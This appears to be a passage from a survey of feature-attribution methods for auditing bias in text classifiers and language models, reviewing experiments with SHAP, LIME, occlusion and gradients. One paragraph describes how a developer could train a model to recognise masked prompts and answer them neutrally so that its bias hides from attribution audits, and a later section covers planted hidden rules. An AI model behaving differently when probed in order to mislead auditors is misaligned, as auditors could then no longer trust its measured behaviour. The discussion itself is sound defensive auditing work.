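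In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) found that, on tweets and Amazon reviews, averaging a word's scores over its occurrences did worse than summing them. They used Anchor, which marks a word as decisive if the model usually keeps its decision while the other words change. For toy reviews, averaging favoured rare words such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths", while summing favoured "it", "the" and "to".

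The two results conflict because the tests differed. Van der Linden and colleagues removed words from every text, while Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 top-ranked words overall, so a ranking that put rare words first left most texts unchanged. Neither test shows which ranking suits a bias audit, where a rare group name may matter a great deal to the few people it describes.

Mor and colleagues propose a compromise score that rises with a word's share of all decisive occurrences and falls with its share of the others. With their setting, the score before smoothing is twice the first share minus the second. If "the" accounts for 5% of decisive occurrences and 6% of the others, it scores 4%. If "broke" accounts for 3% and 0.1%, it scores 5.9% and ranks above "the". A group name that occurs only once would still rank low.

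They also tested some of the words on their list directly. Adding the sentence "It is just a small item" to reviews of the opposite class lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small". This is a sensible way to use a global list: find a word that nobody had thought of, then test its effect in a separate experiment.

Van der Linden and colleagues tried another correction, which discounts words whose importance is spread over several predicted classes. It worked best for sorting posts into 20 topics, but it would be a poor choice for a bias audit. If "Muslim" lowers the probability of approval in both accepted and rejected applications, its importance is spread over both classes, and the discount could push it to the bottom of the list.

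Sorting the texts before averaging is more promising. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) explains a detector of machine-written dialogue. Its separate word lists for each dialogue act (what an utterance does, such as asking a question) identified influential words better than a single list for the whole dataset. An auditor of loan decisions could make one list for home loans and another for car loans.

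### Splitting the gap between two groups

Because Shapley values add up to the model's output, an auditor can split the gap between two groups' average outputs exactly among the words.

Suppose the model gives the same output, φ<sub>0</sub>, for every text once all its words are hidden. The output for text *i* is then

$$f(x_i) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_{ij}$$

with a score of zero for any word that the text does not contain. Averaging over the texts of group *A* gives

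$$\bar f_A = \phi_0 + \sum_j \bar\phi_{j,A}$$

and likewise for group *B*. Subtracting one from the other removes φ<sub>0</sub>:

$$\bar f_A - \bar f_B = \sum_j \left(\bar\phi_{j,A} - \bar\phi_{j,B}\right)$$

Each term on the right is one word's share of the gap.

This solves a problem raised by Model A, the invented loan model that ignored religion but rejected everyone from a poor district. Suppose the output is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and the model approves an application with every word hidden. The poor district's name then gets a score of −1 in 20 of the 100 Christian applications and 60 of the 100 Muslim ones, so its average scores are −0.20 and −0.60. The difference of 0.40 accounts for the entire gap in approval rates. The split points the auditor to the district even if nobody suspected it.

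The split requires, among other things, that the empty prompt give the same output for both groups. If the software replaces each hidden word with a placeholder, a long text leaves more placeholders than a short one, and the outputs may differ. Any difference between the groups' average outputs for the empty prompt then becomes an extra term that belongs to no word.

The scores must also add up for each text, which generally rules out LIME and occlusion. If the model's output varies by chance, this also requires storing its answers. When KernelSHAP uses only a sample of masks, the total is still exact, but each word's share is an estimate.

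Finally, the split applies only to the measure that the auditor explained. Suppose the model approves an applicant when the log-odds of approval are above zero. Three applicants from one group have log-odds of 1, 1 and −2, and three from another have −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average zero, so there is no gap in average log-odds to split, but the model approves two applicants from the first group and one from the second.

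*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, demonstrates the method on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. The inputs are numbers such as income, not words, but the arithmetic is the same. When the simulation under-reported women's incomes, the model predicted a higher risk of default for women, and dividing that difference among the inputs traced it to reported income. In another run, one bias raised women's predicted risk and another lowered it. The overall gap was too small to detect, but dividing it among the inputs revealed both biases.

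The tutorial also says that the split can't distinguish a reporting error from a real difference in income. Income would get the same share of the gap if women really earned less, so the auditor needs outside evidence.

In another run, the simulation under-reported women's defaults in the training data, and the model learned this bias through a shopping score correlated with sex. The split assigned the gap to the shopping score, although nothing was wrong with that score. When the simulation added sex as an input and retrained the model, that share of the gap moved to sex. An auditor can't make this check on a commercial language model because they can't retrain it.

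*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) adds a significance test for whether a feature's contribution differs between the two groups. This helps to separate real differences from those that arise by chance in the sampled texts. The test was designed for tables with a modest number of columns, so an auditor who tests thousands of words would have to correct for the number of tests.

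### What averages hide

Opposite effects cancel in a signed average. If a word scores +0.30 in half the texts and −0.30 in the rest, its average is zero. Splitting the gap among words doesn't solve this, because the cancellation happens within each word's share.

The mean absolute value would be 0.30, but this measure can make noise look like importance. Suppose a word has no effect, but its estimated scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its mean absolute value will be about 0.04. A word that lowers the output by 0.03 in every text, with the same noise, gets about 0.047, which is almost the same. With 1,000 texts, the signed averages would easily separate the two words. An auditor should report both averages, since each can detect a pattern that the other misses.

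Comparing similar applicants also helps. Model B has no overall gap, but among applicants for home loans it approves 80% of Christians and 40% of Muslims. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) derives Shapley values that add up to this kind of gap, between members of two groups who match on chosen characteristics. But the auditor has to know which characteristics to choose. If the effect of religion reverses with something nobody recorded, such as the tone of the application, the opposing effects will still cancel out in the average.

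Averaging scores over all texts also ranks rare words too low. A word that scores 0.6 in one text per thousand averages 0.0006, while a filler word that scores 0.01 in every text averages about 17 times as much. Averaging only over the texts that contain the word restores the 0.6, but it also moves up every other rare word that happened to get a large score once.

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) show that a feature's importance ranking can depend on how its SHAP scores are summarized. Their example is a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns at least $50,000. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP score but second by range, the difference between its highest and lowest score. Capital gain had a higher mean absolute score than hours worked (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the three most important features for only 20%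 of people, compared with 34% for hours worked.

They also tried a range that leaves out the top and bottom 5% of scores, which is less sensitive to outliers. This could be the worst choice for a bias audit, because a word that affects only 1% of texts scores zero in the other 99%, so its trimmed range is zero however strong the effect.

All ten developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. When seven of them saw three other rankings beside the usual one, they became less certain about what the model had learned. That seems like the right reaction. They also worried about the time needed to compare rankings.

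No summary can reveal a bias that is missing from the sample. If a bias affects 1% of prompts, the probability that 50 randomly chosen prompts contain no example of it is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 0.61. An auditor needs 299 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, or about 3,000 if the bias affects one prompt in a thousand. If 50 explanations show no sign of bias, the auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a bias that affects more than about 6% of prompts.

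Running attribution on 299 prompts takes 59,800 queries at 200 masked versions per prompt, while swapping one group word in each prompt and comparing the two answers takes 598. Both figures are minimums, because seeing one case of bias would not establish a pattern.

An auditor can use fewer prompts by choosing ones where bias is likely. If a bias affects 1% of all prompts, and all of those are among the 5% that mention a religion, then it affects 20% of the prompts that mention a religion. The chance that a random sample of 50 of these includes no biased answers is about one in 70,000. But the auditor has to guess where the bias is, and attribution was supposed to make that guess unnecessary.

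### Effects credited to other words

Even with plenty of texts, a word's share of the gap can differ from its effect. In the "Muslim neighbour" example, about a quarter of the effect of swapping the group word was attributed to "loud". If the gap between two groups were divided among words in this way, "loud" would appear as a source of the disparity even if it were equally common in both groups' texts.

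The problem gets worse as more words interact, because each gets an equal share of the joint effect. If approval falls by 0.40 only when "Muslim" occurs together with four particular neutral words, each of the five gets −0.08. The neutral words together get four-fifths of the effect, even though it would disappear without "Muslim".

Proxies can spread a group signal across so many words that no single word stands out. If a style of writing lowers approval through 20 words that score −0.01 each, the total is −0.20, but a single word that scores −0.05 ranks above each of them. First names cause a similar problem. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applications each contain a different first name that lowers approval by 0.10. Averaged over all 1,000 applications, each name scores only −0.0001, while first names as a category score −0.02.

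The auditor can deal with this by adding the scores of related words before ranking them. Gamboa and colleagues group words by theme, but they first drop words that occur fewer than ten times, which would remove all 200 names. Grouping works well for names, which are easy to recognise, but is harder for a style of writing because the auditor has to decide which words belong to it.

Comparing the groups' average scores one feature at a time can also miss differences in how the scores combine. Suppose two features of style each score +0.15 or −0.15 equally often in both groups, but the two scores always have the same sign in group *A* and opposite signs in group *B*. With a baseline of 0.60, the probability of approval is either 0.90 or 0.30 in group *A* and always 0.60 in group *B*. Each feature's average score is zero in both groups, so comparing the averages shows no difference. Yet a lender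 that approves anyone above 0.50 would approve half of group *A* and all of group *B*.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the related criticism that methods comparing only expected scores can miss discrimination through proxies. It proposes testing whether the joint distribution of all the scores depends on the group. That test would detect the difference in this example, as would splitting the gap in the lender's decisions instead of the gap in probabilities.

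### Why error rates need correct answers

Some kinds of bias concern a model's mistakes, and attribution scores don't show which answers were correct. Suppose a classifier flags 30 of 100 comments about each of two groups, so its outputs alone show no difference between them. It catches all the toxic comments, 25 about the first group and 10 about the second. The false positive rate is then 5 out of 75, or 7%, for the first group and 20 out of 90, or 22%, for the second.

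With correct labels, the auditor can apply the derivation above to mistakes too. If the model's output is coded as 1 for flagged and 0 for not flagged, averaging the scores over just the harmless comments splits the gap in false positive rates exactly among the words. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues apply Shapley values to several fairness criteria, including equal error rates. They point out that a model generally can't satisfy all the standard criteria at once, so someone has to choose among them on ethical grounds.

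Labels can also be biased. If annotators marked harmless comments about one group as toxic, a model that copies their labels will appear to have few false positives for that group. Any breakdown of the gap in error rates would then reflect the annotators' mistakes.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that some attribution scores, taken alone, can't reliably show how a model responds to a change in one input. Their result covers methods that, like SHAP, satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is local accuracy with the average output over a set of baseline inputs in place of the output for the empty prompt. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

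Suppose two models use income as their only input. Each gives an applicant a 50% chance of approval and approves 40% of applicants on average. Completeness requires income to have a score of 0.10 in both models. But one model's output may be flat for incomes near the applicant's, while the other's rises steeply. The score is the same because it depends on how the models treat applicants with very different incomes.

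Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs. They assume that the features are continuous, that the baseline includes values some distance from the input, and that the models are flexible enough to take simple piecewise linear shapes away from it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is then a model that has both. It follows that every test based only on the scores satisfies

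$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability that a test detects a model that responds to the feature, and specificity is the probability that it clears a model that does not. Both are worst-case values over all the models considered. A test that detects every responsive model with at least 90% probability must also wrongly flag some unresponsive model with 90% probability, which is the same trade-off that random guessing achieves.

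The theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary text masking, because it requires continuous inputs and a word is either present or absent. The underlying problem remains, though. In a 20-word prompt, the effect of removing a word from the complete text gets only one-twentieth of the weight in its Shapley value. The rest goes to the word's effects in incomplete prompts. In principle, a word could raise the output from 0 to 1 in every incomplete prompt and lower it from 1 to 0 in the complete one. Its Shapley value would be 0.90, although removing it from the actual text would raise the output.

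The theorem's main limit is that no one should expect a real model to behave like that. It shows that scores come with no general guarantee, but not that they fail for the models people use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost all of them, SHAP was close to random guessing, both at telling whether to increase or decrease a feature and at identifying features the output was sensitive to. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the experiments used text, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

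The theorem is consistent with the exact split of a group gap, because the split divides up outputs the model gave, while the theorem concerns what the model would do if an input changed. An auditor can correctly report that "Riverside" accounts for 0.40 of a gap without knowing what the model would do if everyone moved to another district.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show how to avoid this problem by changing the input and querying the model many times. In their example with ten continuous features, about 20,000 queries detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never wrongly flag an insensitive one. Their example needs many queries because it has to search a range of values. Measuring the effect of replacing one particular word with another takes only two queries per prompt if the model's output doesn't vary by chance.

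### When methods disagree

Different methods can give different explanations of the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example where SHAP disagrees with Integrated Gradients, a method based on a model's gradients, and it isn't clear which is correct.

Requiring the scores to add up to the change in output doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose a prompt has three words, and the output rises by 0.60 only if the first two are both visible. Shapley values give these two words 0.30 each and the third zero. Another rule, the Equal Surplus value, gives each word the effect it has alone, which is zero here, then divides the remaining 0.60 equally. All three words get 0.20, including the third, which has no effect on the output. Both explanations add up to 0.60, so an auditor can't use the total to decide between them.

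Amri-Jouidel and colleagues respond by computing five such rules and taking a majority vote. On census data, most of the rules indicated that age and working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged men. A vote shows whether a finding depends on one particular rule, but it is weaker evidence than five independent experiments because the rules use the same model outputs and share several assumptions.

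Occlusion and Shapley values measure different things, so both can be right when their numbers differ. It is better to choose the method according to the question, and the difference is a problem only if the auditor has not decided what they want to know. Some disagreement is noise, which more masked prompts would reduce.

Wang and colleagues note that research on using explanations for fairness, including Balkir and colleagues (2022) and Deck and colleagues (2024), has mostly been qualitative. They also list several more general objections to the practice, including that explanations may not reflect how the model reached its decision. That possibility is a good reason to test an explanation method on models with a known bias before trusting it on others.

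Another objection is that making a model rely less on group words can reduce its accuracy and even its fairness. This concerns one way of repairing models, so an explanation method could still be useful for finding bias if the objection were true.

The most serious objection for an auditor is that a developer can deliberately train a model so that group words get low scores while its decisions remain biased. For example, the model could be trained to detect masked prompts, which often look unnatural, and answer them neutrally. Low scores for group words would then be no evidence that the model is unbiased. This trick would not hide the bias from a swap test, because replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in a complete sentence leaves nothing unnatural for the model to detect.

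## Tests of attribution against a bias that is already known

Researchers can test an explanation method on a bias they have already measured another way, such as by swapping group words, or on one they have planted. Wang and colleagues used swaps to find the comments that toxicity classifiers treated most unfairly, then checked whether explanation methods gave high scores to the group words in those comments. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) planted rules in GPT and Llama models and tested whether explainable AI (XAI) methods could recover them.

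### Scores on identity terms

Wang and colleagues took online comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Each comment mentioned a race (black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to classify the comments. They also asked three small language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether each comment was toxic.

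They calculated each comment's individual unfairness by swapping its identity terms. They then ran 16 variants of explanation methods and recorded the score of the comment's identity term, or the score with the largest absolute value if the comment contained several.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this score correlated with individual unfairness. They calculated the correlation separately for each combination of group and predicted class, such as comments about black people that the model classified as toxic, and then averaged the absolute values. The table shows some of the results for racial bias on Civil Comments.

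| | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent a token inside the model. It has one component for each of those numbers, and an auditor can summarise it by its overall length or by the mean of its components. Attention scores show how much weight the model gives to each token when it processes the others. Wang and colleagues did not test LIME.

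Occlusion did well on BERT, but its correlation of 0.62 leaves about 60% of the variation in unfairness unexplained. On Qwen3-4B, the best correlation, 0.32, leaves about 90% unexplained. KernelSHAP's correlation of 0.02 on Qwen3-4B is no better than chance. The correlations are averaged as absolute values, so even random ones would average above zero, at about 0.025 for 4,000 comments split into four combinations.

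Individual unfairness is never negative, but many attribution scores can be. Suppose an identity term raises the output by 0.3 in one comment, lowers it by 0.3 in another and does nothing in a third, and that swapping the term changes the output by 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The signed scores then have zero correlation with unfairness, while their absolute values match it perfectly. Wang and colleagues think this is why the gradient's mean did so much worse than its length. It is unlikely to be the main reason for KernelSHAP's poor results, because occlusion scores also have signs, and dropping them changed the correlation by only 0.04 on BERT and 0.01 on Qwen3-4B.

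Gradients and attention require access to the model's internals. For a commercial model that outsiders can only query, occlusion was the best of the methods tested.

The same broad pattern appeared on Jigsaw, on the other models, and on 1,000 tweets about men or women that language models classified by sentiment. But Wang and colleagues left out models that write down their reasoning before answering, because those models' predictions depended mainly on the reasoning steps and not directly on the input text. This is a serious gap, since many current models work that way. If the word "Muslim" affects the reasoning, which then determines the answer, an explanation of only the last step could attribute the answer mostly to the reasoning.

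### Did KernelSHAP use enough masks?

KernelSHAP's low scores could result from how Wang and colleagues ran it. KernelSHAP took 0.138 seconds per comment on BERT and 1.374 on Qwen3-4B, while occlusion took 0.330 and 4.204. Most of this time presumably goes into running the model, which occlusion does about once per token, so KernelSHAP seems to have used fewer masked inputs than the text had tokens.

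Wang and colleagues generated KernelSHAP's explanations with Captum, an open library of explanation methods. In Captum's code, KernelSHAP runs the model on 25 inputs by default, although the documentation lists the default as 50. Two of the 25 are the full text and the empty text. With 25 inputs, the timings would fit a text of about 60 tokens on BERT and 76 on Qwen3-4B.

If Wang and colleagues kept the default, the regression had to estimate about 60 scores from 25 outputs. Infinitely many sets of scores fit such data perfectly, and the set that the software returns can be far from the Shapley values. By comparison, the KernelSHAP version for tables in RAPIDS, a collection of data-science software, uses 2,048 samples plus two per feature by default, or 2,168 for 60 features.

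The small sample would particularly hurt a comparison with swaps. The mask most relevant to that comparison hides only the identity term. Occlusion always includes this mask, but under Captum's sampling rule, the 23 random masks for a 60-token comment would have only about a 4% chance of including it.

The timings fit this explanation but don't prove it. Exact Shapley values might also do worse than occlusion, since they include a word's effects in incomplete texts. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with thousands of masks per comment. Until then, the results are evidence against KernelSHAP as Wang and colleagues ran it, but only weak evidence about Shapley values in general, and even weaker evidence about LIME, which weights its masks differently.

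An auditor can check for this problem by running KernelSHAP twice on the same text with different random masks. If an identity term's score changes a lot between the runs, the sample is too small.

### What a score adds to a swap

Wang and colleagues needed a list of identity terms to find those terms' attribution scores. An auditor with such a list can measure individual unfairness directly by swapping the terms, whereas an attribution score is only a rough guide to it.

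Even without noise, occlusion would be an imperfect guide to individual unfairness, because it compares mentioning a group with not mentioning one. Suppose a model gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.10 with no race mentioned and 0.40 with either "black" or "white". Occlusion gives the racial term a score of 0.30, but the individual unfairness is zero because swapping one race for the other doesn't change the toxicity score.

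The obvious use for attribution is to find words missing from the auditor's list. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this with gender. They measured unfairness using 222 words for each gender, but looked at the attribution scores of only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her"). Bias detection worked almost as well with these five as with the full list.

This is encouraging for auditors with incomplete lists, but pronouns are some of the most common gender words, and an auditor would think of them first. The experiment also covered only the scores of words chosen beforehand, so it can't show how often an unsuspected word would stand out from the rest of a text. In the newsgroup example, LIME was useful because it picked out "Posting", which nobody had thought to test. A high correlation for pronouns doesn't show that a method can do this, or how often it would give harmless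 words high scores.

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between how faithful a method is, meaning how well it reflects what the model uses, and how well it detects bias. They measured faithfulness partly by comprehensiveness, which is how far the probability of the prediction falls after the highest-scoring tokens are masked. On BERT, DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the model's layers, had the highest comprehensiveness, 16.1, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Occlusion with absolute values had the highest correlation, 0.66, but a comprehensiveness of only 0.8.

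Across the 15 methods they tried on each model, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness and bias detection is −0.04 for BERT but 0.56 for Qwen3-4B. Faithfulness may therefore be some guide to how well a method detects bias in language models, but 15 related methods on one model are weak evidence.

The two tests also differ in that comprehensiveness depends on the ranking of all the tokens, while bias detection depends only on the identity term. A method could rank the insults in a comment correctly and still misjudge the word "black". An auditor should therefore choose a method by how well it detects bias in cases where swapping identity terms has already shown whether the model is biased.

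### Picking the fairest model

A company choosing between models might pick the one with the lowest scores on identity terms. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on several versions of each model, most of which used a technique meant to reduce bias. They compared seven versions of each BERT-type model and four of each language model. The language-model versions differed only in their prompts.

They ranked the versions by the average absolute attribution score of identity terms on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then compared this with a ranking by average individual unfairness on separate test comments. As a baseline, they measured individual unfairness directly on the validation set. No explanation method consistently matched the baseline, which ranked the versions of the language models perfectly. The baseline also usually takes less computation, so there is little reason to use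 attribution to rank versions by fairness.

Wang and colleagues suggest that techniques for reducing bias also change how explanation methods distribute their scores, so a score of 0.10 may not mean the same thing in two versions of a model. Within a single version, the scores can still help identify which comments the model treats most unfairly.

They also tried to predict disparities between groups, for example by using the difference in the average score of identity terms to predict the gap in accuracy. These predictions were no better than chance. But measuring the gaps directly on the validation set did no better, so the failure may have little to do with attribution.

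The validation sets were probably too small. Suppose 500 comments are split evenly between two racial groups and a model classifies 78% of them correctly. The gap in accuracy then has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. On the test comments, the accuracy gaps of the seven BERT versions ranged from 0 to 3.1 points. An auditor can't rank differences that small with a sample of this size, whatever measure they use. Attribution might still predict large group disparities, but the experiment gives no evidence that it does.

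### Language models and people as judges

A simpler method is to ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B about comments that mentioned race. The judges were Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. Each judge either gave a yes-or-no verdict on bias or listed the five words that had most influenced the prediction, which was flagged if the list contained an identity term. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also flagged the half of the predictions whose identity terms had the largest gradients.

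| Reason for the flag | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness if flagged | Average unfairness if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B said "yes" | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B listed an identity term | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B said "yes" | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B listed an identity term | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Long gradient | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

The predictions Qwen3-4B flagged were much fairer than the rest, so its verdicts were misleading. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but its flagged predictions were still less unfair on average than those with long gradients. This is a poor result because it flagged only a tenth of the predictions, which could have been just the clearest cases. Both judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might do better.

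The half flagged by gradients contains 98% of the total unfairness, which is impressive, but some of this success may come from the model's uncertainty. When the predicted probability that a comment is harmless is close to 1, a small change to any word barely affects it, so both the gradient and the effect of a swap are close to zero. When the probability is near 0.5, both can be large. Flagging the predictions closest to 0.5 might therefore work nearly as well, without any explanation method. Comparing the gradients of identity terms with those of neutral words in the same comment would help to separate sensitivity to identity terms from general uncertainty.

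Wang and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people. Six annotators worked on 48 correctly classified comments about race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. For each comment, an annotator judged its toxicity, then saw explanations from three methods and rated from 1 to 5 how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias, based on each explanation.

Annotators' bias ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 for occlusion with absolute values, 0.40 for attention, 0.34 for ordinary occlusion and 0.25 for KernelSHAP. Showing only the size of each score, not its direction, seemed to help, and four of the six annotators said it made bias easier to find. Annotators rated the explanation based on gradients multiplied by the input as the clearest, but their bias ratings for it had a correlation of only 0.12.

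With 48 comments, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.25 runs from about −0.03 to 0.50, so the study can't establish which method helps people most. It also can't show how much the explanations helped, because annotators didn't rate bias before seeing them. Someone who reads a comment about race may guess that a classifier is likely to mishandle it, and that guess alone could produce some correlation.

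### Models trained to rely less on identity terms

A developer can use attribution during training to make a model less biased. Wang and colleagues did this by minimising

$$L = L_{task} + \alpha L_{debias}$$

*L<sub>task</sub>* is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and *L<sub>debias</sub>* is the average attribution score of the identity terms. A larger α reduces those scores further but also lowers accuracy more.

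The penalty reduced several kinds of bias, but not all of them. One version of BERT used a penalty calculated with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The gap between racial groups in the false negative rate (the share of toxic comments that the model missed) fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell by one point. The gap in false positive rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version selected to keep this gap low.

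This kind of training could lower the attribution scores of identity terms without removing their influence, which would make the model look fairer than it is in later audits. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the bias detection test on versions of BERT trained to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and the lengths of most gradient-based scores still identified the predictions with the highest individual unfairness. Attention did much worse, especially on models whose training had penalised attention to identity terms. Auditors should therefore not explain a model with the same method that its developers used to train it.

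The developers of these models had tried to make them fairer, so occlusion's success on them is no evidence that it would work on a model deliberately built to hide its bias from LIME and SHAP. Wang and colleagues cite *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by Slack, Hilgard and others (2020) for this risk.

### Behaviours planted by instruction

The bias in Wang and colleagues' classifiers came from ordinary training, so the researchers could measure its effects but did not know its exact form. Sovrano wrote the rules in advance and could therefore check whether a method recovered the right one.

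Sovrano asked three GPT and two Llama models to explain thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. When a topic met a certain condition, a program added an instruction to change the style of the explanation. To someone who saw only the topics and explanations, each model appeared to follow a hidden rule.

The rules produced three kinds of behaviour that can misinform readers. Valence framing presents a topic too positively or too negatively, information overload gives too much detail or makes the text too complex, and oversimplification leaves out too much. A language model could show any of these when writing about a particular group, although none is itself a demographic bias.

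The conditions depended on features of the topic, which the model itself had rated from 1 to 5. The simplest rule required several paragraphs if the topic's commonality was rated 5, and a single sentence otherwise. A harder rule required several paragraphs on topics that were both uncommon and fairly positive, and negative framing if they were very positive. The hardest setting also required convoluted language, but only for topics rated 1, 3 or 5 for interdisciplinarity. Sovrano counted each combination of a rule and an affected output measure, such as length or subjectivity, as a separate target, for a total of 14.

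In this experiment, SHAP scored 11 rated features of each topic, including commonality, controversy, technical complication and positivity, rather than the words of the prompt. Hiding a rating doesn't produce a new prompt to send to the model, so Sovrano looked for an existing topic with ratings similar to the altered ones and used the explanation the model had already written for it. Sovrano then combined the scores over all topics to rank the features.

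Reciprocal rank, a standard way to evaluate such a ranking, is 1 if the right feature comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. When only first place counted, SHAP averaged 0.42 on each GPT model and 0.33 on each Llama model. When the top three places counted, the averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.60.

These scores are well above chance but still low. For the rule with one relevant feature, SHAP averaged 0.40, so it ranked the right feature first 40% of the time. A random ranking of 11 features would do so 9% of the time. An auditor who investigated only the top feature would usually have investigated the wrong one.

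The planted behaviour was sometimes weak, which may explain some of the misses, since a method can't be expected to find a rule that barely affects the output. Sovrano measured how closely explanation length followed topic commonality, using a correlation that also detects nonlinear relationships. The correlation was 0.87 for GPT-4o mini but only 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B.

SHAP also ranks features without giving the rule that connects them. It might show that commonality and positivity both matter, but not that the model writes more when a topic is uncommon and positive. RuleFit, an older method, produces such rules. It fits many decision trees to the data, turns each path through a tree into a rule and uses lasso to keep the most useful ones. Sovrano's new method, RuleSHAP, modifies this process so that the trees are more likely to use features with high SHAP scores and the lasso penalises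 rules built on features with low scores.

RuleSHAP ranked the exact planted rule first for 57% of the targets, compared with 31% for RuleFit. It did best on GPT-4o, with 79%, and worst on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 36%. It averaged only 40% on rules with disconnected conditions, such as ratings of 1, 3 or 5.

RuleSHAP improves less on RuleFit if the auditor only wants to know which topics a rule affects. Sovrano also compared the topics covered by each method's top rule with those that had triggered the planted behaviour. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, RuleSHAP's median was 0.76 and RuleFit's was 0.75. RuleFit often found a rule that covered nearly the right topics but was stated differently from the planted one. RuleSHAP's main advantage is therefore that it tends to state the rule correctly, which helps an auditor who has to explain the bias to someone else.

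Both methods produced many rules, including 2,316 from RuleSHAP for GPT-4o, so an auditor has to rely on the ranking. The ranking worked well in one example, where the top rule for GPT-4o correctly combined low commonality with high positivity and was 18 times as important as the next rule.

Sovrano defined the planted rules with the same ratings that the methods later received, so the right features were always among the 11 candidates. This made the test easier for all of these methods, because nobody can guarantee it in a real audit. If a model wrote worse explanations for topics associated with Muslims, and none of the ratings measured that association, the methods could at best find a proxy for it.

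The approach could still be useful for bias spread across a text. An auditor could rate loan applications for formality, grammar and politeness, then check whether SHAP or RuleSHAP connects those ratings with rejection. This avoids dividing the effect of a writing style among dozens of words. But the auditor has to choose the features beforehand, much as they would choose the words for a swap test.

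### Explanations of texts about men and women

Attribution may also work better for one group than for another. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested this with LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on GPT-2 and four models from the BERT family. They measured how faithful and how complex the explanations were, and how much they changed after small alterations to the input.

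Repeating the experiments with different random seeds gave 5,040 combinations of model, dataset, method and measure. The quality of the explanations differed significantly between male and female texts in 72.4% of them. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional threshold for a small effect. SHAP reached this threshold in 59% of its combinations and LIME in 57%, compared with 49 to 51% for three of the four gradient-based methods.

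Such differences could mislead an auditor who compares average scores between groups. If a method gives "she" a lower score than "he", the model may rely less on "she", or the method may be worse at detecting the influence of "she". Measuring faithfulness separately for each group would help distinguish these possibilities, as would checking the scores against the effect of swapping the words.

But the datasets make it hard to tell how often this would happen in a real audit. The largest differences appeared with GECO, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in gender words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence about a man. The model's task was to identify the gender, so male and female sentences were also two different classes, and an explanation method may simply work better for one class than the other.

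Another dataset had a similar problem: the model had to decide whether a sentence expressed a stereotype, and changing the gender also changed the correct answer. In the remaining dataset, the model predicted from short descriptions whether criminal defendants would reoffend. These descriptions did not come in matched pairs, so men and women could also differ in age or criminal record. The differences were generally smaller on these two datasets than on GECO. A better test for an auditor would use matched pairs and a task in which gender should not matter, such as the clinical cases described earlier.

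Dhaini and colleagues argue that the explanation methods are partly responsible. To show this, they trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch, so the models could not have picked up a bias from earlier training. The training data, GECO, contains equal numbers of male and female sentences that are identical apart from the gender words. More than 80% of the runs still showed a significant difference.

Another possible explanation is that a model can learn, even from balanced data, to look for female words and call every other sentence male. Removing "she" would then change its answer, but removing "he" would not, so explanations of the two classes would differ in quality even if the method treated them alike. Consistent with this, Dhaini and colleagues found that different explanation methods usually agreed on which gender had the more faithful explanations for a given model. This suggests that the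 direction of the difference depended more on the model than on the method.

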